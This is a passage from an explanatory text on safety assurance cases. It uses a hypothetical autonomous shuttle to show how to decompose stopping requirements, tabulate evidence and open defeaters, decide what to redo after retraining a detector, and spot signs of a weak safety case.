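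Applying the patterns to the off-road vehicle showed that nobody had clearly stated how its software could contribute to the hazard. One of the vehicle's requirements is a better version of the shuttle's. It requires the vehicle to restrict its speed so that it can stop before hitting an object, and a note lists traction and gradient among the things that affect stopping.

Hawkins and colleagues point out that such a gap in assurance is not necessarily a fault in the system. They helped develop the patterns they tested, and they did not compare their results with those of a team that did not use the patterns.

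Research on defeaters has similar limits. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* draws on six safety arguments from ten papers. It includes only papers that contained defeaters, so it cannot show how common they are. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and found that teams record defeaters in ad hoc and inconsistent ways. They propose a standard record that meets 16 criteria and demonstrate it on two systems, but have not yet tested it with users. It is reasonable to expect a search for defeaters to find gaps in an argument, but these studies do not measure how many dangerous flaws it would miss.

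### The shuttle's evidence in one table

The shuttle team cannot answer the objection about rain with more evidence, because the objection is correct. It has to change the design. Suppose it adds a fourth child requirement, S1, which limits the shuttle to 30 km/h on dry roads and 25 km/h on wet ones. The assumption about grip, D2, becomes that dry roads allow at least 3.21 m/s² and wet roads at least 2.1 m/s². The evidence for the revised decomposition might then look like this:

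| Evidence | What it shows | Open defeater | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process records | The team logged its assumptions and reported its derived requirements | The log has no source for grip on wet roads | Friction measurements on the wettest parts of the route |
| Trace table and satisfaction argument | Why P1, C1, B1 and S1 should be enough | Nothing tells the shuttle that the road is wet | A requirement on a sensor or on the operator |
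| Review | People outside the team looked for gaps | None of them knew the route | A second review by the route manager and a tyre engineer |
| Solver proof | V1 follows for a pedestrian who is in the path at 15 m | People step out closer than that | A decision by V1's owner on which cases to cover, and new requirements to match |
| Detector tests | Recall of 95% per frame | The detector may miss the same people in every frame | Results per approach, for each group of people and kind of weather |
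| Network verification | Tiny pixel changes do not alter the output | A raindrop on the lens changes far more | Probably nothing, so P1 should not rest on it |
| Simulation | The shuttle stops in thousands of combinations of conditions | The simulated road may have more grip than the real one | A sample of the same runs on a track |
| Wet-track stops, with components held at their limits | The child requirements are enough on that surface | Wet leaves may be more slippery | Friction tests all autumn, and no service below 2.1 m/s² |

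Three of the open defeaters concern grip, and the proof also depends on grip through D2. Good friction measurements would therefore strengthen half the entries in the table, but a badly calibrated friction meter would weaken them without anyone noticing.

An assessor should not accept the claim while these defeaters are unresolved, even if the claim is limited to dry days, because a detector that always misses wheelchair users creates a danger in any weather, and so does a pedestrian stepping out at 10 m.

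### After the detector is retrained

If the team closes every defeater and then retrains the detector on more images of rain, some of the evidence will describe the old detector.

- **Redo:** the detector tests for each group and kind of weather, the network verification, and any simulations or track stops that used the old detector.
- **Recheck:** the labels on the new images, the reasoning that leads from P1 to the performance target, and the time the new network takes to process an image.
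- **Keep:** the solver proof, the friction measurements, the brake tests, and the track stops in which the team set the detector's report at exactly 15 m.

Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper describes a closely similar case. A team has checked its method for judging test results against the previous version of a system, and the requirements have since changed a little. Bloomfield and Rushby give the earlier check no weight without further evidence about what the change affects. This is slightly harsh for a retrained detector, because the old results are still a good guide to which groups to test first, although they cannot support a claim about the new detector.

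The team can plan for this. One of Gohar and colleagues' criteria is that the record of an unresolved or changing defeater should state what will trigger a new assessment. For the defeater about wheelchair users, the trigger would be any retraining.

### Signs of a weak decomposition claim

In 2006 a Nimrod aircraft, XV230, was lost over Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, which Hawkins quotes, called its safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and essentially a paperwork exercise. Hawkins also warns against writing the safety case after the design is complete, when there is pressure to show that the system is safe and it is too late to influence the design. The dates in the project's records should show whether the case was written that late.

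A trace matrix offered as the whole argument is another bad sign. The assessor should be able to find out from the documents why B1 requires 4 m/s² and not 1 m/s².

The part of a proof to check is its list of assumptions. If the list is missing, or gives "engineering judgement" as the source for the assumed road grip, the proof shows only that its conclusion holds if the assumptions do, and nobody has validated those assumptions.

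A review report with no findings should also worry the assessor. In the inspection experiments, a single team typically found about a third of the planted faults, so an empty report is more likely to result from a light review than from flawless requirements. A report that approves each requirement without reasons is little better. The assessor can ask the reviewers which failures they tried to construct and why each attempt did not work.

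Some teams argue that they allocated integrity levels by the rules of their standard, which is legitimate but doesn't show that the component requirements keep the intent of the original. *A Pattern to Argue the Compliance of System Safety Requirements Decomposition* (de Oliveira, Braga and colleagues, 2014) provides a template for this argument, though its title makes it look like evidence that the intent is kept. Under ISO 26262, for example, two redundant components developed to level B can share a safety requirement graded D, the highest level. A team could follow these rules perfectly for the shuttle's brakes without asking how much grip the road has.
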